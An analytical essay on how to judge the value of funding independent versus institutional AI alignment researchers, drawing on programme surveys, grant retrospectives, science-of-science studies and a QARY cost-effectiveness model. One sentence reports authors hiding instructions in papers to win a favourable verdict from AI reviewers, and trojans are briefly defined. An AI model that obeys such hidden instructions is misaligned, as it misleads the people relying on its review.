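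One respondent said that writing a research proposal and preparing a five-minute talk took quite a bit of time away from research. Another called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome" and said the people they had met through MATS made a world of difference. At the time of the survey, 29% of respondents were doing alignment research independently, so a comparison of MATS alumni with independent researchers would count some people in both groups.

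MATS reports that 32 respondents to its 2025 alumni survey named research or technical skill as a benefit of the programme, 30 named a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections, and 21 a reference from their mentor. A résumé and a reference help someone get a job without improving their research, so employers may hire many of a programme's alumni even if it adds little to what each of them can produce.

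The same table allows a rough check on whether longer mentoring leads to more publications. It sorts 106 respondents by their latest cohort, and some cohorts appear to be the six-to-twelve-month extension. Of the 54 people in those cohorts, 65% had published since MATS, compared with 62% of the 42 whose latest cohort was the main programme in the same years. This small gap is weak evidence, because the extension fellows had had less time to publish since finishing and everyone in the table had chosen to answer. Otherwise, one might expect a larger gap, since the extension fellows had more mentoring and MATS had selected them twice.

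In a recent recruitment notice, MATS reports more than 500 researchers and more than 200 papers with over 12,300 citations. That is about 0.4 papers per person and 60 citations per paper. To judge whether those numbers are good, we would need to know what similar people produce without a mentor, which nobody seems to have counted.

AI Safety Camp commissioned an outside evaluation, Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*. Only 24 participants (about 10%) answered the survey, so Arb also looked up the careers of 101 people from three camps. Excluding camp projects, 21 of them had published on AI or AI safety after the camp but not before it. Some of the 21 had already done research in AI or a related field. Excluding them left eight people (7.9% of the 101) whose careers the camp had plausibly changed. Arb estimated the likely rate at 5% to 10% and the cost at $6,000 to $60,000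 per new researcher.

Looking people up avoids survey response bias, but Arb still had to judge who would have entered the field anyway. It also assumed that a few weeks at a camp can't change anyone's long-term productivity. Arb estimated how many people the camp brings into alignment, so a funder can't use its figures to work out how much more a supervised researcher produces.

The other fellowships provide less evidence on this question. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Chris Clay reviewed more than 600 alumni profiles from nine fellowships and provisionally found that about 80% were still working in AI safety. He was still looking for people to help him study how many would have entered the field without a fellowship. Pivotal's fellows rate its quality at 8.8 out of 10, but Pivotal warns that such scores are easy to game and aren't the same as research impact.

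### Why selection gets in the way

In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, audited how 17 such programmes evaluate themselves. None had published a comparison group, not even a follow-up of rejected applicants, and only two gave the response rate for their surveys.

Without a comparison group, it is hard to tell how much a programme helped its alumni. MATS and Pivotal both reject more than nine in ten applicants. Their alumni may do well because of the mentors, or because the programmes chose talented and determined people who would have done well anyway.

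In the 2024 MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, which Thomas-Walters thought might be the most significant finding. She reasoned that people this motivated would probably have found their way into alignment research anyway. That may be right, but someone willing to work unpaid for three months to have a mentor presumably expects to learn a lot from the mentor.

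Selection is far from precise, though. MATS (2026), which appears to be an internal analysis of several cohorts, found that applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. A coding test helped predict who got in but not how mentors rated them afterwards. The ratings cover only people who were admitted, so applications might predict more across the whole pool. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher's retrospective ratings of 60 junior researchers. The two who turned out strongest had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

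If selectors can barely tell the last person accepted from the first person rejected, the two are probably about equally able. Thomas-Walters proposes using this for a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above a cutoff score with people just below it. Researchers could check, for example, who works full-time on AI safety eighteen months later. Since the two groups started out similar, the programme is the most likely cause of any gap. Much of the information is public, so nobody would need to fill in a survey.

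MATS would be an awkward place to try this. Its composite score decides only which applicants mentors see, and mentors almost never choose anyone who only just gets past that stage, so nearly everyone close to the cutoff, on either side, ends up without a place. A better comparison would be between people who narrowly got an offer and those at the top of the waiting list. There are few of them in any one year, so Thomas-Walters would pool several programmes to get a large enough sample.

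Ryan Kidd of MATS replied in the comments that the programme mainly aims to get talented people into the field faster. He said its most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear, and that mentors volunteer their time and want to choose whom they work with. His point about mentors is a fair objection to handing out places by lottery, as one commenter suggested, but his reply is less convincing against a study of past applicants, which wouldn't change who gets in. Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but had never published the findings.

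Another worry was that a programme may exist mainly for its best few participants, while a study around the cutoff covers only the weakest. Thomas-Walters answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, but neither side had data. Even a perfect cutoff study would measure the combined effect of a mentor, peers, a stipend, housing, compute and a line on a résumé. To isolate the effect of supervision, a funder would have to give two similar groups the same money and only one of them a mentor.

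### Scientists with freedom, and scientists with small grants

Supporters of individual grants often point to *Incentives and Creativity*, a 2011 study by the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso. They compared 73 life scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with 393 others who had similar records, had won prizes early in their careers and relied on the US National Institutes of Health. The Hughes institute appoints people for several years, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction, while the NIH grants paid for defined projects and had shorter review cycles. The economists gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the Hughes investigators, and followed both groups before and after the appointments. They estimated that an appointment raised the number of papers by about 39% and the number among the most cited 1% by about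 96%, though the investigators also had more flops.

The institute may have noticed promise that didn't show in anyone's publication record, in which case some of the difference is due to selection. Even if the funding caused all of it, that would be a good argument for long, forgiving grants but a poor one for working outside institutions, because scientists in both groups had university laboratories with students and equipment. The Hughes investigators were also employed by the institute while they stayed at their universities. They supervised others, and the institute freed them from having to promise specific results.

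In alignment, the closest equivalent would be five years of unrestricted funding for an established research lead at a nonprofit or university. A six-month grant to someone working alone also gives them freedom, but they have to start thinking about renewal after three months. In that respect it is more like the project grants that did worse in the study.

In *Big Science vs. Little Science* (2013), Jean-Michel Fortin and David Currie compared individual researchers' funding with four years of their papers and citations. The researchers worked at universities in three disciplines and had grants from Canada's main science funder. Those with more money had only slightly more impact, and the increase was generally less than proportional, so large grants bought less impact per dollar. Researchers whose funding went up didn't reliably produce more afterwards.

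This is some reason to spread money among more people, though it's equally a reason to fund two small nonprofits rather than one big one. It doesn't show that very small grants to independents are a bargain. Universities were already paying the Canadian researchers' salaries and providing their buildings, so a small grant could go straight to a student or a piece of equipment, whereas an independent has to cover living expenses from the grant first.

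### Lone inventors

*Lone Inventors as Sources of Breakthroughs*, a 2010 paper by Jasjit Singh and Lee Fleming, is the closest of these studies to the question about independents. Singh and Fleming judged more than half a million patents by how often later patents cited them. They found that lone inventors were less likely to produce a breakthrough and more likely to produce something very poor, especially if they didn't belong to an organization.

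Singh and Fleming thought that collaborators reject more bad ideas and can combine their knowledge in more ways. The range of experience within a team, and its outside contacts, explained part of the difference between teams and people working alone. If alignment works the same way, funders can't justify a weak average among independent researchers by counting on them for rare great successes.

The patent finding may not apply to alignment research. Patents cover inventions that somebody thought worth the legal fees, and a company has lawyers and a budget for this while a lone inventor doesn't. Engineers at other companies may also be more likely to notice and cite a company's patent than a lone inventor's. Alignment theory needs no factory and often no laboratory, so an outsider should be at less of a disadvantage there than in a field like pharmaceuticals. The finding is also about the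 quality of each patent and doesn't account for how many people worked on it.

### Small teams and large ones

The best-known evidence for small groups concerns disruption. In their preprint *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, Wu, Wang and Evans (2017) analysed more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. The version published in *Nature* in 2019 covered 65 million works, according to a summary in *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019).

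The researchers wanted to know whether later work builds on a paper alone or on the paper together with its sources. The usual formula for their disruption index is

D = (N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R)

N_F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references. N_B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and N_R is the number that cite at least one of the references but not the paper. If the three numbers are 60, 20 and 20, then D = (60 − 20) / 100 = 0.4. D ranges from +1, when the paper has completely displaced its sources, to −1, when every later paper that cites it also cites its references, so it has developed an existing idea.

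In these data, disruption fell steadily as teams grew. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the most cited 5%, and their papers were 72% more likely to be among the most disruptive 5%. Teams of ten were 50% more likely to write a highly cited paper but seldom wrote a very disruptive one. Small teams also drew on older and less popular work. This was partly because small and large teams study different things, but nearly two thirds of the effect remained when Wu and colleagues compared the same person's papers with small and large teams and allowed for subject.

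These rates are per paper, but a funder pays for people. If five solo authors each spent as long on a paper as each member of a five-person team, together they would produce five times as many highly cited papers as the team. Team members often work on several papers at once, though, and do only part of each. Without knowing how many hours went into the papers, one can't tell which arrangement got more from the same five people.

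Two other results in the preprint are reasons for caution in applying it to alignment. The pattern held in about 90% of disciplines, but the consistent exceptions included engineering and computer science. Researchers in those fields publish mainly at conferences, and the data covered only journals. Much alignment research is computer science, and some of it appears only on websites. Also, among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged support from large government agencies, small teams were no more disruptive than large ones. The researchers suggested that reviewers may prefer safe proposals, or that a small team with a funded plan feels obliged to stick to it. Asking small groups for a detailed plan might therefore make their research less disruptive. Unrestricted grants might avoid this, but the preprint didn't test them separately.

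### The argument about the disruption index

The finding that small teams are more disruptive is now disputed. *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026) attributes it to the length of reference lists. Large teams cite more papers, and the more papers you cite, the more likely it is that someone who cites you will also cite one of them. That lowers D even if your work is just as original. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were about as long as those of solo authors, average disruption rose with team size.

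Huang and Xie also devised a new measure that scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results. In their test, the new measure ranked a Nobel Prize-winning paper above an ordinary one about 98% of the time, compared with 73% for the old index. Across 47 million papers, disruption on the new measure rises from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. They don't claim that adding people makes a paper more disruptive, since larger teams may also have more money or choose different topics.

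The reply came within the month, and Lingfei Wu, the first author of the original study, was among its authors. Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, argue that the new measure makes almost any famous paper look disruptive. The score against a single reference is

d = (N − 2a) / (N + b)

where N is the number of papers that cite the paper in question, a is how many of those also cite the reference, and b is how many cite only the reference. This can't be negative unless a is more than half of N. Take a paper with 1,000 citations and a reference with 400. Even if all 400 also cite the paper, the score is (1,000 − 800) / 1,000 = +0.2. Most reference lists contain many little-cited papers, and these pull the average up.

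Lin and colleagues cite a 1995 paper that repeated a recent breakthrough in the physics of ultracold gases with a different element and on a larger scale. The paper later helped win a Nobel Prize. The old index gives it −0.55, which seems about right for work that extended someone else's discovery, and the new measure gives it +0.61. Of 511 Nobel-winning papers, 107 had negative scores on the old index, and all but one of these had positive scores on the new measure. Lin and colleagues also found that, among papers with equally long reference lists, those by teams were more likely than those by solo authors to be in the most developmental 5%.

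The equal-length comparison in the reply covers only the developmental end of the scale, while Huang and Xie's deletions concern the average. Large teams might write more of the strongly developmental papers and still be more disruptive on average. Until someone resolves this, a funder shouldn't give much weight to the claim that small teams are more disruptive.

Neither result would settle much about supervision. A doctoral student who publishes with an adviser counts as a team of two, and an employee with a demanding manager can be a solo author. An independent researcher with four collaborators counts as a team of five.

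### No usable number

This evidence doesn't support a figure for how much an independent researcher produces compared with the same person in an organization. Singh and Fleming's study of inventors gives some reason to think that working alone and unaffiliated usually makes results worse, but it doesn't measure how much worse in alignment. The MATS survey is compatible with an organization multiplying a researcher's output by 4.5 and with it having almost no effect. If these were the limits on what an organization adds, an independent would produce between 22% and 100% as much as the same person in a post. The low end falls short of every break-even ratio in the earlier examples, including the theorist's 24%, while the high end meets them all.

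## Comparing outputs that differ in kind

Any figure for how much an independent produces needs a unit of output, and alignment researchers produce very different things. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) describes some of what the Long-Term Future Fund paid for in those eleven months. Joshua Clymer got $1,500 to rent computers and produced a paper and a benchmark. His main result was negative: models that learn to follow instructions on easy tasks don't naturally follow them on hard ones, even when they probably have the knowledge to. Alignment Ecosystem Development, a small nonprofit, got $99,330 to build and maintain websites and other tools for people in the field. Other grants have led to a forum post proposing a research agenda, or to a newcomer learning to do research.

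At those prices, a year of website maintenance had to be worth 66 papers like Clymer's to match their value per dollar. But his grant covered only computing. If he also spent three months on the paper, at $100,000 a year, it cost $26,500, and the break-even figure falls to fewer than four papers. The cost is easy to correct, but there is no agreed way to work out how many papers a website is worth.

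### Two papers on one method

The comparison should be easier when an independent group and an institution do nearly the same work. This happened in 2023 with sparse autoencoders, small networks that split a language model's internal activity into separate features, many of which people can interpret. A group that included independent researchers Logan Smith and Hoagy Cunningham published a paper on the method, and Anthropic published similar work around the same time.

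The fund paid Smith $40,000 every six months for two years, or $160,000, and gave Cunningham $20,000 for six months. The $180,000 total also paid for some of Smith's other projects, and it leaves out whatever their collaborators cost. Anthropic hasn't published the cost of its paper. At the $631,000 a year estimated earlier for a company researcher, $180,000 would pay for one person for three to four months. If Anthropic's paper took four researcher-years (an invented figure), it cost about $2.5 million, and the independents' paper only had to be worth 7% as much to match it per dollar.

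Linch Zhang, a fund manager who isn't an expert in the field, thought the two groups' work was among the year's most meaningful progress in AI safety. A senior figure in technical safety who read a draft strongly objected, arguing that Anthropic's paper was much more valuable because it gave other researchers enough evidence to build on, while the independents' results were inconclusive. Zhang found these arguments "plausible but not overwhelmingly convincing".

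The senior figure could be right that Anthropic's paper was "much more valuable", and the grants could still have been good value. The phrase could mean ten times as valuable or twenty. At the invented cost, the independents produced more per dollar if the multiple was ten, but less if it was twenty.

The timing makes it even harder to credit either funder. If Anthropic would have published anyway, the independents made the idea available at most a few months sooner and gave the field a second set of results to check against the first. Anthropic's paper also added less than it would have if nobody else had been working on the method. Zhang believed that Anthropic later hired some of the independents the fund had paid to study the method, so the grants may also have helped Anthropic recruit.

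### What a citation count misses

Citations are easy to count and don't depend on one judge's taste, but they work badly when an idea is published in several forms, as steering vectors were. A steering vector is a pattern that researchers add to a model's internal activity while it runs, to change its behaviour without retraining it. The fund gave Alexander Turner and his team $115,411 for this line of work in March 2023, and they first published it on LessWrong. Two of his collaborators then received $40,000 to turn that post and an earlier one into academic papers with the help of outside writers.

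The result was *Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart et al., 2023). Gavin Leech, the technical writer, spent 190 hours on it. The work also included new experiments, which made the team more confident that the method leaves a model's other abilities intact, according to the forum summary *ActAdd*. Still, when Zhang reviewed the grant in 2024, neither of the two papers had appeared at a conference or in a journal. That August, *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Rimsky, Gabrieli et al., 2024), a follow-up by a partly different group that included Turner, appeared at the main computational linguistics conference and won an Outstanding Paper award.

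A funder who counted peer-reviewed papers in early 2024 would have found that $155,411 in grants had produced none. A few months later, the funder would have found one, a prizewinning follow-up that the grants had paid for only indirectly. A citation count would also include the preprint, but people who learned the method from the follow-up might cite only the follow-up.

Sorting papers by affiliation doesn't help either. The preprint has seven authors. One listed his affiliation as "independent researcher", and the others listed DeepMind, Anthropic, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the University of Bristol, Arb Research and MATS. Counted by affiliation, the preprint would be institutional research, although grants to a team had paid for much of it. Successful independent researchers also often take jobs, and papers they finish afterwards carry the employer's name.

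Citation counts probably favour institutions, because their researchers write more conference papers, have more colleagues who will notice and cite their work, and sometimes have a publicity department. Citation counts also undervalue negative results, software and advice, whoever produces them. For example, a negative result may keep ten people from starting a bad project, but they won't cite it because they won't have a paper to cite it in.

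### Alignment research outside peer review

Much alignment research never goes through peer review, and people disagree about whether that matters. Marius Hobbhahn told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Reviewing is also hard, unpaid work, and many overworked academics in machine learning now leave it to ChatGPT, so a paper that passed review may not have been read carefully. ICML, a major conference, has condemned the practice and forbidden authors to hide instructions in their papers asking an AI reviewer for a favourable verdict.

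Forum posts get detailed comments within days, but their readers mostly share the writer's assumptions already. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore mainstream venues and so keep rediscovering old methods. The Alignment Forum, the more selective offshoot of LessWrong, admits authors who have earned the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual venues. They told him they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, didn't know how to write papers for them, or were too busy.

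The second answer suggests that counting only peer-reviewed work would hurt independents most. A university or company researcher usually has a colleague who knows what reviewers expect, while Turner's collaborators needed a grant to pay for that help. Judging work by its reception on a forum favours independents who are well known there over academics who are not.

Companies also filter their research before anyone outside sees it. A former OpenAI employee described policy, legal and communications staff combing through papers for unflattering implications, and said this affected which projects people were willing to start. Such a company's published papers understate what its researchers have learned, and the missing results may be the ones most relevant to safety.

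The fund hoped academic criticism of the steering-vector work would make alignment research more rigorous and draw in mainstream researchers. Oliver Habryka, who evaluated several of Turner's grants, was less keen on academic form. He regretted the formal presentation of Turner's earlier theorems about why AI systems might seek power, because it led readers to overestimate how strong the results were. Turner seems to have regretted it too.

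Peer review mainly checks whether a paper's claims hold up. That check is worth having, but it doesn't measure how useful the claims are if true. A funder who wants the check without the conference could pay reviewers directly, and at least one nonprofit already pays them to evaluate research wherever its authors have posted it.

### Asking experts

In principle, experts can compare outputs as different as a theorem and a website. For the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute's *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, six researchers each spent one to two hours rating 15 works, from a forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. An app showed them two works at a time, and they estimated how many times as valuable one was as the other.

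The six raters put the works in fairly similar orders but disagreed widely about how much more valuable one work was than another. One rater's top work was worth about 130,000 times as much as his bottom one, while another's was worth about four trillion times as much. Individual raters also contradicted themselves. One thought a work was twice as valuable as a second, which was 100 times as valuable as a third, which was twice as valuable as a fourth. The first should then be worth 2 × 100 × 2 = 400 times as much as the fourth, but when he compared the two directly he said 33.

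The works were unusually varied, and nobody spent long evaluating them. But a follow-up experiment on nine AI safety grants that Open Philanthropy made in 2018 had similar trouble. Most participants estimated by two methods, and their two ranges for the same grant often didn't overlap. After an hour of discussion the group mostly agreed. They may have pooled what they knew or deferred to whoever sounded most confident.

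Experts also favour what they know. Zhang, one of the six raters in the first experiment, gave a higher value than the others did to a forum question that Zhang had written. Habryka couldn't find anyone else to explain Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical work to him simply, so he relied heavily on references. An independent theorist whose work few people understand may get a low rating because they have no colleague to explain it. Regular readers of LessWrong would probably overrate the independents who post there. A unit like the QARY turns such judgments into explicit weights, which somebody still has to supply.

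### Adoption, jobs and prices

Researchers who use a method have at least spent their own time testing it, which was the senior figure's argument for Anthropic's paper. But adoption favours methods and tools over theory, and favours institutions that can afford a convincing demonstration on a large model and maintain the software. It also follows fashion. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, two interpretability researchers, joked in 2024 that students needed advisers, funders needed grantees, and there was free pizza. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in one branch of the field "misguided", and Google DeepMind has since cut back some of its work in that branch.

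Judging grants by later employment favours those to junior independents, because someone who already has a job can't be counted as newly hired. The evaluator who recommended $50,000 for six months of Joseph Bloom's interpretability research also encouraged him to apply to safety organizations, thinking people generally got more done there. If one had hired him in the second month, the grant would have counted as a success, even though he might have dropped the research it was paying for. A researcher like Wentworth, who does valued work and stays independent, would count as a failure. Anyone who thinks alignment researchers at AI companies drift into making models more powerful would also want to subtract some of those jobs instead of adding them.

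A funder's decision to fund someone again is harder to dismiss, because the funder has seen the earlier work and could have spent the money on other grants. The fund gave Turner $30,000 in 2020 and approved $220,000 for him in 2023. Habryka didn't expect much from Turner's research directions, but still thought these were probably among the fund's best grants of recent years, partly because Turner's results had shown Habryka that he was at least partly wrong.

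But willingness to pay also depends on how much money is available. The fund's bar rose at the end of 2022 when donations fell, peaked around September 2023, and by the following spring had returned to about its early 2023 level. A grantee could have been denied a renewal in September 2023 for work that would have earned one the following April. Successful research can also make a funder less willing to pay for more of it. Zhang and colleagues report that the fund became stricter about interpretability grants because other funders had moved in, partly thanks to advances by the fund's own grantees.

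Pay also depends on what a researcher will accept. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, asked for a stipend of $71,000, far less than he could have earned elsewhere. A company may pay an engineer several times that because a competitor would. If funders judged the value of research by what researchers are paid, company research would look best almost by definition.

Even managers at the same fund may disagree about a grant. The manager who investigated the websites grant strongly supported it, while two others who looked at it closely weren't convinced it met the bar. The grant was approved by a vote. The fund generally leans towards grants that one manager is excited about, on the theory that a committee that picks grants everyone mildly likes will miss the great successes.

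### What became of 23 grants

Nuño Sempere, who also ran the rating experiments, tried judging results grant by grant in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021). He looked at 28 grants from two rounds that were at least two years old. He left out five, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest. *April 2019* (Habryka, 2019) describes the larger round, which went to 21 recipients after an unexpected donation of about $715,000 led the fund to reopen applications.

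| Sempere's verdict | Grants | Amount |
|---|---:|---:|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| **Total** | **23** | **$803,650** |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) met or exceeded Sempere's expectations. He gives a success rate of 30% to 40%, apparently because he included the five grants he didn't judge. The rate would be 74% if all six obscure grants had succeeded, and 65% if they were left out. Those six were also larger than average, at about $48,000 each against $35,000, so they matter even more to a donor who counts dollars rather than grants.

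Sempere searched Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and mostly didn't contact grantees. At first he took a lack of search results as a sign of failure. When he followed up on some of these grants, he found that a few people had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. Relying on searches favours recipients who have a website and post regularly, and probably favours organizations over individuals.

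Sempere also rated grants relative to his expectations, so a small project that beat low expectations can rate higher than an ambitious one that did more good but fell short of high expectations. One of his two published examples is an earlier grant of $39,000 to Miles, whose average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere rated it more successful than expected, but he couldn't tell whether the videos had led anyone to do research or donate.

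When a reader asked, Sempere said that individuals had done better than organizations, though the sample contained few organizations. Most individual researchers had visibly done well, and those who hadn't seemed to have vaguer plans, but he acknowledged that he might be calling those plans vague because they had failed. Recipients who had already done similar work did significantly better, which fits the higher bar Gleave set for people without a track record.

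Sempere shared his verdicts on each grant with some of the fund's managers but didn't publish them. He thought most of the unsuccessful grantees had taken reasonable risks, and that a mistaken public verdict could do a person disproportionate harm. This is a drawback of evaluating individuals, because an organization can survive a bad review more easily than a 24-year-old looking for a first job can.

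### The evaluations the fund promised

In 2023 a manager of the fund said it was carrying out retrospective evaluations, mostly with outside groups to reduce bias, and expected to publish them eventually. The evaluations would especially cover grants that paid people to learn new skills, and the manager hoped to share data within a few months. The fund has since closed, apparently without publishing any of them. Zhang and colleagues list the managers' other writings from May 2023 to March 2024, and none is a retrospective. They do describe the outcomes of several grants they chose to highlight, but warn that these were probably unrepresentative.

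The fund may not have had time to evaluate its grants. According to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, a former manager's account, it went from 34 grants in 2020 to 263 in the year to March 2023 and struggled to answer applicants promptly. The former manager had no particular reason to think that grant quality had declined, but a decline would have been hard to notice without evaluations. Another small fund, with the equivalent of 1.3 full-time staff, preferred to publish only overall success rates and highlights, because grantees might be less candid if it made individual failures public.

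Outsiders can't easily find the missing information. In the eleven months to March 2024, 38 of the Long-Term Future Fund's 141 grantees asked for anonymity or for no public report. Those 38 received about a quarter of the money.

Asking grantees what happened is cheaper. The blog Astral Codex Ten runs its own grants programme and published recipients' self-reported updates, one and three years after the grants, in *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*. Many recipients hadn't replied, some because the request went to their spam folders. Someone whose project failed also has less reason to reply. EA Funds has since merged with the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). According to CEA's *Building sustainable momentum*, CEA has hired a director for a new strategy and evaluation team. That team could at least check what happened to the people who never answered.

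### A million dollars spent two ways

Even perfect measurements of two dozen grants might not show which form of research is better, because a few large successes may account for most of the value. In the experiment on Open Philanthropy's grants, many participants thought one of the nine grants was worth more than the other eight together.

Suppose a funder can spend $1 million on ten independents at $100,000 each or four employees at $250,000 each. Each independent has a 3% chance of a large success worth 100 units and otherwise produces one unit. Each employee has a 5% chance of a large success and otherwise produces four units. All these numbers are invented. The expected totals are

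Independents: 10 × (0.03 × 100 + 0.97 × 1) = 39.7 units

Employees: 4 × (0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 4) = 35.2 units

The independents are better by about 13% on average. But here is what the funder is likely to see:

| | Ten independents | Four employees |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance of no large success | 74% | 81% |
| Total with no large success | 10 | 16 |
| Total with one large success | 109 | 112 |

In about three years out of four, none of the independents has a large success (0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74). In those years they produce ten units between them, less than the employees' minimum of 16. The independents produce more only when they have more large successes than the employees, which happens in about 22% of years. A funder who tried both for a year and kept whichever group produced more would therefore usually keep the employees, even though they are the worse choice.

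A longer trial helps only a little. After ten years and $10 million spent on each kind of research, the independents would have about a 59% chance of being ahead. Raising that to about 84% would take about 230 years of results, or 230 funders who each tried both for a year and shared their data.

Luck can also make independents look more productive than they are. In 23% of years, exactly one independent has a large success, and the group's total is 2.7 times its long-run average. Someone who started studying independents because of a famous result would be looking at one of those years.

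The answer also depends on probabilities that a small sample can't estimate precisely. Independents are the better buy only if each has more than about a 2.5% chance of a large success. A review of 23 independents, the same as the number of grants Sempere judged, would find no large success 50% of the time if the true chance were 3%, and 63% of the time if it were 2%. Finding none would hardly help a funder tell these cases apart, even though independents are the better buy in the first case and institutions in the second.

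The result also depends on the value of a large success. At 50 units instead of 100, the employees move very slightly ahead, with an expected total of 25.2 against 24.7 for the independents. The six researchers who compared 15 works disagreed by much more than a factor of two about how far the best exceeded the rest.

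## Published estimates and what drives them

The probabilities in that example were invented, but a few people have tried to estimate what a dollar of alignment funding buys. In July 2023, the Center for AI Safety published the most detailed attempt, a set of models that measure results in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One of the posts explaining the models, *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, also estimates the value of funding a scientist or doctoral student directly.

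### How the model counts research

One QARY is 2,000 hours of research (40 hours a week for 50 weeks) by a research scientist of average ability for machine learning. The definition assumes the scientist works now, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which aims to stop people from fooling a model with specially altered inputs.

The modellers count an hour of a scientist's time as 1, a professor's as 10, and an engineer's or PhD student's as 0.1. They weight hours by the researcher's ability and the topic's relevance in the same way. For example, they would trade ten hours of work on adversarial robustness for one hour on a topic with a relevance of 10.

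The expected total for one person is

QARYs = S × A × ∫₀⁶⁰ h(t) × r(t) × p(t) × d(t) × k(t) dt

S is the weight for the person's role and A is their ability. The other terms can change over a career, so each depends on t, the number of years from now. h is the share of a full working year spent on research, r is the topic's relevance, p is productivity compared with the person's peak, d is the discount for later research, and k is the probability that the person still works in AI. The integral adds up the product of these five terms over 60 years. The modellers then subtract what the same person would have produced without the programme, and divide the difference by the cost.

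Their simplest example is a $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a scientist. Those who do would start research in two years and continue until year 60. If all the other weights are 1, each student is worth 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs. Without the programme, they would have worked on topics irrelevant to safety, so there is nothing to subtract. Ten students produce 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per million dollars.

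That example doesn't discount future work. In their real estimates, the modellers value research done a year from now 20% less than research done today. They argue that early work in a young subfield attracts other people to it, and suggest that interpretability might now have 20% more researchers if it had started a year sooner. With this discount, the 58 years of work in the example are worth about 2.9 years of work today, and the programme's yield falls to 2.9 QARYs per million dollars.

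### A scientist and a doctoral student

The two direct-funding estimates are for hypothetical people:

| Recipient | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Scientist, one year | $500,000 | 84 | about 170 |
| PhD student, five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | about 35 |

Some readers couldn't see how one year of funding could produce 84 years of research. The figure is this high because both people have ten times the average ability and work on trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in a model and triggered by a particular input. The center gives trojans a relevance of 10, so the scientist starts with 10 × 10 = 100 QARYs. Discounting within the year and slightly below-peak productivity reduce this to 84.

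In the comments, someone who evidently knew the model well also gave a rough calculation for the student. The same 100 is multiplied by 0.1 for the role, 0.5 for productivity, 0.5 for discounting and 5 for the number of years, which gives 12.5, and more exact inputs bring it down to roughly the published figure. (At 20% a year, the average discount over five years is closer to 0.6, so one of the other inputs must be quite a bit lower than in this explanation.)

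A year of the student's time costs a tenth as much as a year of the scientist's but yields 1.7 QARYs, about one forty-eighth as many. The scientist's time therefore yields almost five times as many QARYs per dollar.

The model has no input for whether a scientist has an employer, so an independent researcher and an employee with the same cost and the same weights would get the same score. To compare the two, a funder would have to decide how much having an employer changes a person's productivity or choice of topic, and the studies of supervision didn't provide a usable number for that.

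### What happens when one input changes

Only two rows of the next table are the center's estimates. The others are illustrations that change one or two of the center's inputs and repeat the division. The $180,000 figure for the independent researcher is the size of Wentworth's later grant.

| Case | QARYs per $1 million | Origin |
|---|---:|---|
| Scientist | about 170 | Center's estimate |
| Scientist of average ability | 17 | Illustration |
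| Scientist who would otherwise do work half as relevant | 84 | Illustration |
| PhD student, role weight 0.1 | about 35 | Center's estimate |
| PhD student, role weight 0.5 | 174 | Illustration |
| Independent at $180,000 with the scientist's output | 467 | Illustration |
| Independent at $180,000 with 36% of that output | 168 | Illustration |
| Independent at $180,000, role weight 0.1 | 47 | Illustration |

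If a PhD student's hour is worth half of a scientist's instead of a tenth, the student becomes as good a purchase as the scientist. The center based its figure of a tenth partly on how few PhD graduates become scientists and on how much more often scientists are cited. That evidence suggests the average scientist is better than the average student, but in the model both are already ten times better than average, and it isn't obvious that such a student's hour should still count for a tenth of the scientist's.

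The independent researcher's 36% is $180,000 divided by $500,000, which is the same as the break-even ratio. The funder also has to choose a role weight. Someone with a PhD and a grant might count as a scientist or as a student who never got a scientist's job, and that choice alone changes the result from 467 to 47. The center's list of roles doesn't include independent researchers, so it never had to make this choice.

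The estimates also depend on what the researcher would have done without the funding. The center assumes that its scientist would have done nothing relevant to safety, so the funder gets credit for the whole year. If a nonprofit's new hire would otherwise have done work half as relevant elsewhere, the yield falls to 84. An independent researcher costing $180,000 who would otherwise have left the field could then match that yield with only 18% of the hire's output.

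Relevance ratings can change the estimate more than any other input. The modellers rate topics from 0 to 100 according to the center's views, and they say two plausible sets of ratings could produce results that differ by a factor of a thousand. A grantee whose agenda is rated zero has no value in the model, however small the grant. Since many independents work on agendas that no organization has adopted, their scores would depend heavily on who assigned the ratings.

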